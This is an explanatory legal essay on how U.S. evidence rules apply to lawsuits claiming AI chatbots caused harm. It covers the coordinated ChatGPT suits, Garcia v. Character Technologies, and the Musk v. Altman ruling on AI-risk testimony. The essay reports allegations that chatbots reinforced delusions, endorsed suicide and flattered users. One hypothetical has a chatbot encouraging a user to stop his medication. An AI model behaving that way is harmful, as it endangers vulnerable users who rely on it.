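# How the Rules of Evidence Affect Proving in Court That an AI System Caused Harm

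## What a court must decide before it can blame an AI system

In the United States, people who say that an AI system injured them mostly sue under tort law, the part of civil law that makes a wrongdoer pay for harm. The person who sues is the plaintiff, and the defendant is usually the company that built or ran the system. The plaintiff has to prove a set of facts, and the law of evidence controls which documents, witnesses and test results the court may consider when deciding whether they are true. Most of that law is older than the technology. California enacted its Evidence Code in 1965, and Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975.

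Many of the current suits concern OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), a judge agreed to group twelve of them as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). JCCP stands for Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, which puts similar cases from different California counties before one judge. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves.

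### What the plaintiff has to prove

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at sixteen, filed the first of these suits. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they object to ChatGPT's design and to the lack of a warning, and plead each objection as both negligence and strict product liability. They plead both because a jury that finds the company's conduct reasonable, and therefore not negligent, can still hold it strictly liable based on the product itself.

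A negligence claim has four elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of reasonable care, the defendant breached that duty, the plaintiff suffered harm for which the law allows compensation, and the breach caused that harm. The judge decides whether a duty existed, and the jury normally decides the rest.

Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California has used two tests for strict liability over a product's design. Under the first, the plaintiff must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the second, the plaintiff must show only that the design caused the injury, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how grave and how likely the danger was, and whether a safer design was feasible and at what cost. The second test is unusually favorable to plaintiffs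 because the defendant bears the burden of proof on the hardest engineering question. In a negligence claim over the same flaw, the plaintiff bears that burden.

A court can hold a company liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the company knew of the risk or, in strict liability, could have known of it from the best scientific knowledge of the time. Ordinary users must also have been unlikely to recognize the danger themselves, and the lack of a warning must have contributed to the harm.

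Strict liability applies to products, but OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, called it unclear whether the doctrine will extend to language models, because courts have typically treated software as a service. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles the question there by counting software as a product if companies put it on the market after December 9, 2026.

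The plaintiff must prove causation for each of these claims. California juries decide whether the conduct or defect was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Even if a chatbot is badly designed and its maker was careless, the maker owes the plaintiff nothing if the defect did not contribute to the injury.

The plaintiff must prove each element by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that it is more likely true than not. This civil standard is much lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a juror who finds two explanations equally likely must still decide against the side that carries the burden of proof. Punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, require stronger proof. In California, the plaintiff must show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence.

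### From complaint to appeal

A case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the facts they expect to prove. The defendant may respond that those facts, even if true, would give the plaintiff no right to compensation. This response is a motion to dismiss in federal court and a demurrer in California's courts. In ruling on it, the judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and hears no testimony. Federal judges also require the allegations to make the claim plausible. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, Elon Musk's company xAI lost its suit because even its revised complaint did not plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used xAI's confidential information.

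A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss has not yet proved anything about causation. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go forward. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it, and she declined to hold, at that stage, that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. She had only Garcia's allegation that the app contributed to Sewell's death, and she had to accept it for the time being. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had heard the evidence. Both the federal rules and the California code bar a plaintiff from using a settlement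 to prove that the defendant was liable, so the settlement does not establish causation either.

News that a case "can proceed" sometimes means only that a judge has ruled on a procedural question. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported that a federal judge declined to pause one suit while a similar one ran in state court. He considered the overlap between the two suits and did not address what caused the deaths.

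In the next stage, called discovery or disclosure, each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. The lawyers who petitioned the San Francisco court for coordination expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses for the first eight cases, and to collect terabytes of records.

Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. A plaintiff who has alleged causation but has no admissible evidence of it loses at this stage. The judge may not choose between believable witnesses, and if the evidence leaves a real dispute, the case goes to a jury. In *Musk v. Altman*, for example, the judge said at a hearing that a jury must decide whether Sam Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not convert to a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit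 Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026).

Shortly before trial, lawyers file motions in limine, which are requests that the judge admit or exclude particular evidence. These motions can shape a trial more than the opening statements do. In California's litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health, the two sides disputed whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence gives jurors another explanation for the harm, but it may also turn them against a family for reasons unrelated to the apps.

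At trial the judge rules on objections and instructs the jury on the law. The jurors decide which witnesses to believe, what happened and how much money would compensate for the harm. Nine of twelve jurors can return a civil verdict in California, while a federal jury must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. But a judge alone decides claims under California's Unfair Competition Law, which many of the ChatGPT plaintiffs also invoke.

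Appeal judges hear no witnesses and decide questions of law afresh, but they leave a jury's finding alone if substantial evidence supports it. They seldom overturn a verdict because of a mistaken evidence ruling unless the mistake probably changed the result. An appeal can also end a claim that no jury has heard. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court agreed with the trial court that four school districts could not pursue negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies.

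### Admissibility, sufficiency and weight

Suppose that an engineer wrote to a colleague before a chatbot's launch that its self-harm filter "gets weaker in long chats". The judge first decides admissibility, which is whether the jury may consider the message at all. Is it genuine? Does it bear on a disputed fact? Does an exception to the hearsay rule cover it? (Hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that its content is true.)

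Even if the judge admits the engineer's message, the plaintiff cannot win on it alone, because nothing in it shows that this user had a long chat or that the chat contributed to his death. The judge must also decide sufficiency, which is whether all the admitted evidence, taken together, could support a finding for the plaintiff. If chat logs and a psychiatrist's testimony supply the missing evidence, the jurors decide how much weight the message deserves. They may trust the engineer, or they may conclude that he had run only one test and was guessing.

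People often confuse whether evidence is relevant with whether it proves the plaintiff's case, but proof requires much more. Under Federal Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters more or less probable, and section 210 of the California Evidence Code is similar. So a document can easily be relevant and still leave the plaintiff far short of "more likely than not".

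The rules of evidence depend on whether the case is in state or federal court. A state judge in San Francisco applies the California Evidence Code. A federal judge in the same city applies the Federal Rules of Evidence, even to a claim under California tort law. Under the federal rules, however, state law governs privileges and the effect of presumptions for such claims.

The same two deaths have led to one suit under each code. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after long use of ChatGPT. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the state case centers on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal case on whether it contributed to his suicide. Much of the proof will presumably be the same. The two codes agree on most points but not all, so a document shown to one jury could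 be excluded from the other case.

### What is different about proof when the product is an AI model

Unlike a crashed car, which an engineer can still inspect, an AI system may no longer exist in the form that the user met. The developer can retrain the model, rewrite the hidden instructions that steer it or adjust its filters, all under one product name. The coordination petition describes all eight of the first ChatGPT cases as involving the same version, GPT-4o, with harms in or after April 2025, but someone will have to prove that the version was the same. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. ChatGPT can also store personal details and use them in later conversations, so two people using it on the same day may not have faced quite the same system.

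A language model can also answer the same message differently each time. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, repeating the step until the answer is complete. A user may get a helpline number the first time and a dangerous answer the second. A safe answer in a courtroom demonstration therefore does not prove that the model never gave a dangerous one, and a single dangerous answer is little evidence of how often the model gives them.

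The developer normally holds the conversation logs, the safety tests and the internal messages about both, while a bereaved family may have only a locked phone. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father who is suing OpenAI over the death of his fifteen-year-old son Mathias, went three months without information while the police examined the boy's devices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Courts can order developers to disclose such records on a very large scale. In a copyright case brought by newspapers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million user logs with identifying details removed, and she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

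### The main disputes

Apart from the quarrel over products and services, the parties to AI injury suits disagree, or can expect to disagree, about the following:

- **Duty:** OpenAI denies that it could have foreseen a mass shooting at Florida State University or had a duty to warn of it, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.
- **Relevance:** Plaintiffs want jurors to hear about the dangers of AI in general, and defendants want the trial confined to one product and one injury.
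- **Hearsay and authenticity:** A chat log mixes a person's statements with a machine's output, and lawyers must find a route into evidence for each.
- **Causation:** When a user chose to die or to kill, the defendant will say that the choice, or an illness that came before the chatbot, was the real cause.
- **Statistics and reruns:** Feeding an old conversation to a model again may reveal how the model tends to respond, but the rerun is not the original event.
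- **Experts:** Hardly anyone outside the developers has studied these systems closely, so judges must decide whose methods are reliable enough, as one already had to in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash with a driver-assistance system.
- **Past behavior:** Harm to other users may help to show a defect, or it may only persuade jurors that the company is a bad one.
- **Later fixes:** A safeguard that arrived after a death looks like an admission to one side and like responsible maintenance to the other.
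- **Missing records:** Someone has to bear the loss when the decisive log no longer exists.
- **Comparison:** Jurors would find it easier to judge one developer's precautions if they could measure them against a rival's, provided that the two are comparable.

### Where the coordinated ChatGPT cases stand

The Raines sued on August 26, 2025, and seven more suits followed on November 6. The plaintiffs in those seven suits petitioned for coordination. OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents Suzanne Adams's estate, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on February 3, 2026. He paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge could take over, and until then he barred discovery motions and challenges to the complaints. In March, Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the Judicial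 Council's first batch contained ten actions, two fewer than Murphy's order lists.

The proceeding went to Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco and has grown quickly. At a hearing on July 24, the plaintiffs' lawyers told him that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Swift expected litigation that could last years. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that by August 4 Schulman had appointed four co-lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, and had warned them to work together without undue delay. In October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including Habib's, and expected them to join the proceeding. Eight state attorneys general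 sued OpenAI separately in the same week, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

On December 1, 2026, The San Francisco Focal counted 33 coordinated suits and still listed whether the chatbot is a product or a service as a central legal question. The orders described here settle who runs the litigation and where, but not whether GPT-4o was defective or harmed anyone. The coordinated cases remain separate. The families can share what they learn about GPT-4o's design and testing, but each must still prove what the chatbot did to one particular person.

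## Which facts about AI danger are relevant

A lawyer who wants jurors to hear that AI is dangerous must be able to tell the judge which fact in the case the danger would help prove. In federal court, the judge applies three rules. Rule 401 defines relevant evidence. Rule 402 makes relevant evidence admissible unless another law excludes it. Rule 403 lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if risks such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value as proof.

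### Rules 401, 402 and 403

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has some tendency to make a fact more or less probable and that fact is "of consequence", meaning that it matters under the law governing the claim. The committee that drafted the rule explained both requirements in notes included in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011). It wrote that relevance exists only as a relation between a piece of evidence and something that a party may properly prove in the case. Whether the risks of AI are relevant therefore depends on the claim.

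A fact of consequence can be an element of the claim or a step toward proving one. For example, the fact that a chatbot user was awake at three in the morning may help show that he, rather than his brother, typed a message sent at that hour.

The drafters deliberately set the second test low, and explained why with a line from McCormick's evidence treatise: "A brick is not a wall." They also described evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true. For example, a spoken warning does not show that a man knew of a danger unless he heard it. Similarly, a memo about delusional users is poor evidence of what a chief executive knew if it stayed on an engineer's laptop.

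Unlike the federal definition of relevant evidence, California's requires the fact to be in dispute (Evidence Code section 210). If a developer conceded that chatbots can worsen delusions in some people, testimony offered only to prove that point would be irrelevant in San Francisco Superior Court. It would still be relevant in federal court, although the judge could exclude it as a waste of time.

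Under Rule 402, irrelevant evidence is never admissible, and relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a federal statute, another evidence rule or another rule prescribed by the Supreme Court bars it. The rules on hearsay, privilege and expert opinion are exceptions to this default.

Rule 403 lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers "substantially" outweigh its probative value. The dangers are unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasted time and needless repetition. The word "substantially" favors admission, so if the value and the danger are about equal, the jury hears the evidence. Section 352 of the California Evidence Code gives state judges a similar power.

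Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it pushes jurors toward a decision on an improper ground. The UNC School of Government's *Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time [Rule 403]* (2021), a guide to North Carolina's matching rule, lists anger, sympathy and fear as examples. Lawyers often call evidence prejudicial when they mean only that it hurts their side, but a treatise chapter, *Rule 403 "Balancing"*, points out that a judge who excluded evidence for that reason would have to start with confessions. Before excluding anything, the judge should consider whether a limiting instruction, which tells jurors to use the evidence for one purpose and ignore it for another, would be enough. The federal drafters added that the judge may also consider whether the party can prove the same point another way.

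### Probative value as a ratio

Evidence scholars often express probative value as a likelihood ratio. To find it, take the probability of seeing the evidence if the disputed fact is true, and divide it by the probability of seeing the same evidence if the fact is false. The ratio then tells a juror how far to move:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the juror's odds before hearing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

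Suppose a family must prove that a chatbot's self-harm filter failed during their son's last conversation. The log no longer exists, but his phone shows that the app was open for six hours that night. Based on the other evidence, a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that the filter failed. An expert then testifies that, among users in similar distress, 60% of conversations in which the filter fails last this long, compared with 20% of those in which it works. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying these odds by 3 gives 0.75, which converts to a probability of 0.75 divided by 1.75, or about 43%.

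Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 such conversations, the filter fails in 20, and 12 of those are long. It holds in 80, and 16 of those are long. So the filter fails in 12 of the 28 long conversations, or 43%.

The phone record more than doubles the probability, from 20% to 43%, but the family would still lose because the standard is "more likely than not". To pass 50%, they need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio above 4. A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 3 would raise the probability to 69% if it were independent of the phone record. A server record of the same six hours would add almost nothing, because it would largely repeat what the phone record shows.

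In these terms, evidence satisfies Rule 401 if its ratio for some fact of consequence is not 1. A ratio below 1 helps the opponent. Judges do not ask jurors to calculate this ratio, and in most cases nobody has the percentages. The formula is still useful, because a lawyer who uses it has to say how much more likely the evidence would be if the fact were true than if it were false.

### Why general warnings prove little about one injury

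Suppose that the same family calls an expert who testifies that AI could cause a catastrophe unless developers learn to control it. Even if he is right, his claim would be just as true, and he would have given the same testimony, if the filter had worked on the night their son died. The ratio for this disputed fact is therefore 1, and the juror's estimate stays at 20%.

The family's lawyer could reply that if AI systems in general are hard to control, a failure by this one is a little less surprising. That is fair, but the effect is small. A likelihood ratio of 1.05 would move the juror from 20% to about 21%. Her starting figure may also include much of this effect already, since she probably starts at 20% rather than 1% because she knows that such systems fail.

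Even a ratio of 1.05 technically satisfies Rule 401, so a dispute over general AI risk will probably be decided under Rule 403. There the judge weighs the evidence's small probative value against the chance that fear will distract jurors from the filter.

The ratio also depends on which fact the lawyer is trying to prove. Suppose a developer's chief executive publicly warned, before a product's launch, that chatbots might deepen users' delusions. The warning has a ratio close to 1 as evidence that the product deepened a particular user's delusions. Its ratio is very high if the lawyer is instead trying to prove that the company knew of the risk, because an executive who had never heard of the problem would be unlikely to warn about it. A judge could admit the warning to prove knowledge and instruct jurors not to treat it as proof of causation.

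### Stuart Russell's four opinions

In *Musk v. Altman*, a federal judge had to apply these rules to testimony about AI risk. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He sued in 2024, and the claims that reached trial were that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves by building a for-profit business. Musk cited the danger of AI to explain why the promise of a nonprofit had mattered, though he did not allege that an AI system had injured him. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he testified that people could prevent AI from "killing us all" only if nobody seeking a profit controlled it.

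Musk's lawyers hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. Russell offered four opinions:

1. AI is powerful and will transform society.
2. Unless people invest in understanding and controlling it, AI carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider social effects.
3. Companies and governments have very strong reasons to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, in spite of the risks.
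4. If people do not deal with the risks adequately, the results could be catastrophic.

OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude all four. The regional news site Local News Matters covered the hearing on March 13, 2026. OpenAI's lawyer accepted Russell's credentials but said the opinions were personal views without enough science behind them. When the judge indicated that she would probably let Russell testify, the lawyer asked her to at least exclude testimony about the risk to human survival. He said Russell had put that risk at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, which would compound to between 10 and 26 percent. He argued that jurors who heard this might start to worry about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers gave no figure of their own and relied on estimates by industry leaders.

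In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued on March 25, Gonzalez Rogers allowed the first two opinions. OpenAI had objected that Russell had not studied its safety practices. She found that his views could still help jurors decide whether the company had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit, because the power and risks of AI were directly related to Musk's theory. She also did not find the opinions unfairly prejudicial, given that Musk had started a for-profit AI company himself.

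The judge also allowed the third opinion. OpenAI said the opinion rested only on Russell's word and an anonymous news article. She pointed to his long experience in the field and his work on safety policy, and noted that he had also cited the enormous private investment in AI.

She excluded the fourth opinion for two reasons. First, Russell had cited other people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed at the hearing that Russell did not adopt those figures as his own. An expert may not simply pass on what others have said outside court. (She also applied the reliability test for experts, which a later section covers.) Second, she found under Rule 403 that, to the extent the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

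She did not find that catastrophe was impossible or even unlikely. The likelihood ratio helps explain why the figures mattered so little to Musk's claims. The founders' beliefs about AI in 2015 are relevant to what they promised one another, but the true chance of extinction hardly is, since they could have made the same promise whether it was 1 percent or 20 percent. Musk also had other evidence of what they believed. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), the jury saw a message in which Altman told Musk that he planned a nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely.

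Other rulings in the same order follow similar reasoning. The judge barred questions about Musk's alleged ketamine use. A drug-related memory lapse during the negotiations might have been relevant, but OpenAI had no other evidence that he took ketamine or of how it would have affected him. She allowed evidence that he attended the Burning Man festival in 2017 because it was relevant to how much attention he was paying to the negotiations. Whether evidence is unfairly prejudicial depends partly on who the jurors are, and at the hearing she had told Musk's East Coast lawyer that Burning Man is no big deal in the Bay Area.

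She also let OpenAI's witnesses testify that the company had negotiated its restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but barred them from saying that neither official had objected to it. Nobody from either office was going to testify, and she did not want a "mini-trial" about the negotiations. For similar reasons, she admitted evidence about Musk's company xAI only within limits.

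### What the jury heard

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. On April 30, before the jurors came in, the lawyers argued again over what Russell could tell them. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, protested that many experts took these risks seriously and that "we all could die". The judge answered that Russell could testify about the risks she had found credible.

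She then extended the limit beyond Russell by instructing both sides not to discuss the dangers of AI to humanity during the trial, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, adding that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

Her March order had excluded one opinion from one witness, partly because of the figures behind it. By the end of April she was keeping the whole subject of AI safety out of the trial. According to Law360, both sides kept accusing each other of caring too little about safety, and she repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence about it or arguing it at length. Some jurors sent in questions about AI safety, and she did not let the lawyers respond.

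Russell still told the jury about many dangers. The Associated Press reported that he listed racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and emotional attachments that lead some chatbot users into psychosis. He said that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage, and that this "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity.

Musk could say more about the dangers of AI than his expert could. Asked on the stand to describe AGI, he told jurors that AI would be smarter than any human by the following year and that he had long had "extreme concerns" about it. NTD quotes him as saying earlier in the trial that AI could cure every disease but "could also kill everyone". AP described this as getting around the judge's guidance, but his testimony was relevant in a way that a scientist's forecast was not, because he was explaining why he had funded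 a nonprofit. His fear could help explain that decision whether or not it was justified.

### How the case ended

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, so they never decided whether it had betrayed its mission. According to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), they concluded that he had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before he filed. The verdict was advisory, so the judge did not have to follow it, but she agreed and immediately dismissed the claims, including the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

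Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports 11 days of live testimony and more than 20 witnesses, but the trial did not settle whether there had been a breach of trust. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

The way the case ended makes it a weak precedent on AI risk. A trial judge's evidence rulings do not bind other judges, and an appeals court may never need to review the ones in this case. Even if Gonzalez Rogers was wrong to exclude the fourth opinion, an appeals court would probably treat the mistake as harmless, because Russell's testimony about extinction could not have changed when Musk learned what OpenAI was doing.

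### Did the limits hide what mattered most?

Molo thought it "more than a little ironic" to keep jurors from hearing about risks that he described as scientifically accepted. After the verdict, Local News Matters similarly complained that a researcher who is perhaps the world's most distinguished in AI safety could not tell the jury about the worst that might happen. The jurors' questions suggest that they felt something was missing.

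The complaint is strongest on the question of breach. If OpenAI promised to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, how badly it broke that promise may depend on how much was at stake. Jurors who heard about lost jobs and misinformation, but not about extinction, might have seen the nonprofit structure as a mere preference, when the founders had meant it as a safeguard.

Which facts are relevant depends on the legal claim. Musk had to prove that his donations created a charitable trust and that the defendants breached it, and OpenAI could still win by showing that he had sued too late. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had given the money without conditions, and the likelihood of human extinction had no bearing on whether he had. Testimony about that risk could also have led jurors to decide the case by which billionaire they would rather trust with a dangerous technology. The judge seems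 to have had this in mind when she remarked, according to TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die* (2026), that some people do not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands.

Fear is also a bigger problem with this evidence than with most. Jurors in a defective tire case can reassure themselves that they use another brand, but jurors who believe that AI may kill everyone will think they are in danger themselves.

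Given the claims that Musk brought, the judge had the stronger argument about extinction. Her refusal to let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about safety is harder to defend, because she had already ruled that the risks of AI were directly related to Musk's theory. A short answer drawn from Russell's second opinion would have taken little time. She also could not keep the subject out of the jurors' minds. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) described regular protests outside the courthouse and called the risks of AI, including extinction, a backdrop to the proceedings.

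### When danger is an element of the claim

In the coordinated ChatGPT cases, danger is part of the claims. Jurors would have to consider how dangerous the design was and whether OpenAI failed to warn of a risk it knew or could have known about, so a judge could not sensibly tell them that the trial is not about safety.

The danger still has to be the one that the claim concerns. One danger on Russell's list from Oakland was that emotional attachment to a chatbot can end in psychosis. Testimony about that was background in Musk's case, but in a suit by the family of a user who became delusional, it would bear directly on whether the design was dangerous. Testimony about racial discrimination or extinction, which were also on the list, would not help that family, because a jury judging GPT-4o's design has to weigh the risks of that design.

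Defendants may sometimes want jurors to hear about the general dangers of AI. A company has no duty to warn of a danger that ordinary users already recognize, so OpenAI could offer years of alarming headlines as evidence that the public knew about the danger. The plaintiffs would probably answer that reading about superhuman machines didn't teach people that a friendly chatbot might reinforce a user's delusion.

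The trial that Gonzalez Rogers imagined, about whether AI has damaged humanity, would need a different kind of claim. Suppose a state asked a court to block the release of a model because the model might cause a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe would then be the main fact in dispute, and alarm at a high probability would be a reasonable response to the evidence. Her second reason for excluding Russell's fourth opinion, the danger of unfair prejudice, would largely disappear. Her first reason would still apply, since an expert who merely repeated other people's estimates would have no opinion of his own to offer.

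## How chat logs, company documents and model outputs get admitted

A judge can keep a relevant document out of a trial. The party offering it must authenticate it, which means showing that it is genuine. If that party uses an out-of-court statement in the document to prove that the statement is true, the hearsay rule also applies. Both rules are hard to apply to chatbot conversations because a person wrote part of the text and software generated the rest.

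### The hearsay rule

Federal Rule 802 and section 1200 of the California Evidence Code exclude hearsay, a person's out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that what it says is true, unless an exception applies. The main reason is that the other side can't cross-examine the person who made the statement. If a witness testifies that a car ran a red light, the other side's lawyer can ask her where she was standing and how well she sees at night. If the court has only a letter from her, the lawyer can't ask her those questions.

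Whether a statement is hearsay depends on what a party wants to prove with it. Suppose a mechanic told a driver, "Your brakes are failing." Those words are hearsay if the driver's victim offers them to prove that the brakes were failing, but not if she offers them to prove that the driver had been warned, because he was warned whether or not the mechanic was right.

### The user's messages

Suppose a man with bipolar disorder talks to a chatbot for weeks, stops taking his medicine and dies in a car crash during a manic episode. His family sues the developer, claiming the chatbot persuaded him to stop. His messages were out-of-court statements, so the family needs a hearsay exception for each one it wants jurors to accept as true.

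Messages about what he felt or intended at the time, such as "I'm scared of these pills" or "I'm going to throw them out tonight", are the easiest to admit. Rule 803(3) and section 1250 of California's Evidence Code cover statements about the speaker's present state of mind, including plans and motives. People rarely misremember what they are feeling now, but they may lie about it. Section 1252 lets a California judge exclude a statement made in circumstances that suggest it is untrustworthy.

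A message such as "I stopped taking them on Monday" is harder to admit, because the state-of-mind exception does not cover past events reported from memory. In federal court, the family could try Rule 803(4), which admits statements made to get medical diagnosis or treatment. The drafters wrote that the listener might be an ambulance driver or a relative rather than a doctor. A lawyer could argue that what a man tells a chatbot when asking about his medicine also qualifies. California has no general exception of this kind.

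The family may not need a hearsay exception. Suppose it argues that a well-designed chatbot would have urged him to call his doctor. The message "I stopped taking them on Monday" then matters because the software received it and still encouraged him, which is true even if he was lying about the pills. The judge can admit the message for this purpose and tell jurors not to treat it as proof that he stopped, which a blood test could provide instead.

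The developer has an easier time in California because, under section 1227, the hearsay rule does not exclude a dead person's statements when the defendant offers them against the family in a wrongful death suit. If the man once typed "I was like this for years before I found you", the developer could use the message as evidence that his illness came first. The federal rules have no such provision, so a developer in federal court would need a different hearsay exception.

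### The chatbot's messages

The chatbot's half of the conversation is not hearsay, because the rule covers only statements by a person. Courts had already reached this conclusion about simpler machines. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), a case about a red-light camera, the California Supreme Court found that the Evidence Code does not provide for statements by machines. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the coordinates Google Earth had added to a map pin were not hearsay because the program had generated them, but would have been if a person had typed them.

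The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output either. It reasons that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and that nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

The family would probably win this point even if the law treated a chatbot as a person. It offers the chatbot's message "You were right to stop" to show what the man read before he acted and how the product behaved, not to prove that he was right to stop. The plaintiff in a tire case would similarly show jurors the burst tire.

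Employees write some of the text in a chatbot product, including the hidden instructions that steer the model and possibly the helpline notice that appears when a filter detects talk of suicide. An instruction such as "keep the conversation going" is not an assertion, so it is not hearsay. The notice is the company's own statement, which the family can use against the company under a rule described below.

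When one side shows jurors part of a conversation, Federal Rule of Evidence 106 and section 356 of California's Evidence Code let the other side add the parts jurors need for a fair picture. If the family shows the five worst replies, for example, the developer could add earlier advice to see a doctor.

### Emails, system cards and test records

Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it. The usual concern about hearsay, that the speaker can't be cross-examined, carries little weight when the party objecting is the speaker. The rule also covers what a company's employees write about matters within their jobs while they work there. In the example from the opening section, an engineer wrote that a self-harm filter "gets weaker in long chats". A federal judge could admit that message to prove that the filter did get weaker, even if the engineer had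 no authority to speak for the company.

California's rule, section 1222, is narrower. The company must have authorized the employee to speak for it on the subject, and courts usually look for someone of high rank. A head of safety would probably qualify, but a junior engineer probably would not. The family could still use the engineer's message to prove that a manager who read it knew of the problem, or call the engineer as a witness. The same message could therefore prove more in the federal suit over the Soelberg deaths than in the state one.

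The rule about a party's own statements applies only when an opposing party offers them. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which reports on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. A plaintiff can use the card against the developer. But if the developer offers its own card to prove that the model refused 98% of dangerous requests, the card is hearsay. The developer would then have to call someone who ran the tests or rely on the exception for business records.

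Rule 803(6) admits a record if someone with knowledge made it at about the time of the event and the business regularly makes and keeps such records. Results that staff file after every weekly safety test would probably qualify. A custodian can confirm in writing that a record meets these conditions, but the opponent can still keep it out by showing that it is untrustworthy.

A special test that the company ran at its lawyers' request after a death probably would not qualify as a business record. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to admit a railroad's report on a crossing accident because such reports were useful mainly "in litigating, not in railroading".

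A single test file may contain both people's statements and machine output. If a human tester marked an answer "unsafe", the mark is a statement, and the hearsay rule can apply to it. Developers often use a second AI model to do the marking. The hearsay rule does not apply to that model's marks, and the parties have to argue instead about how well it grades.

### When the author does not testify

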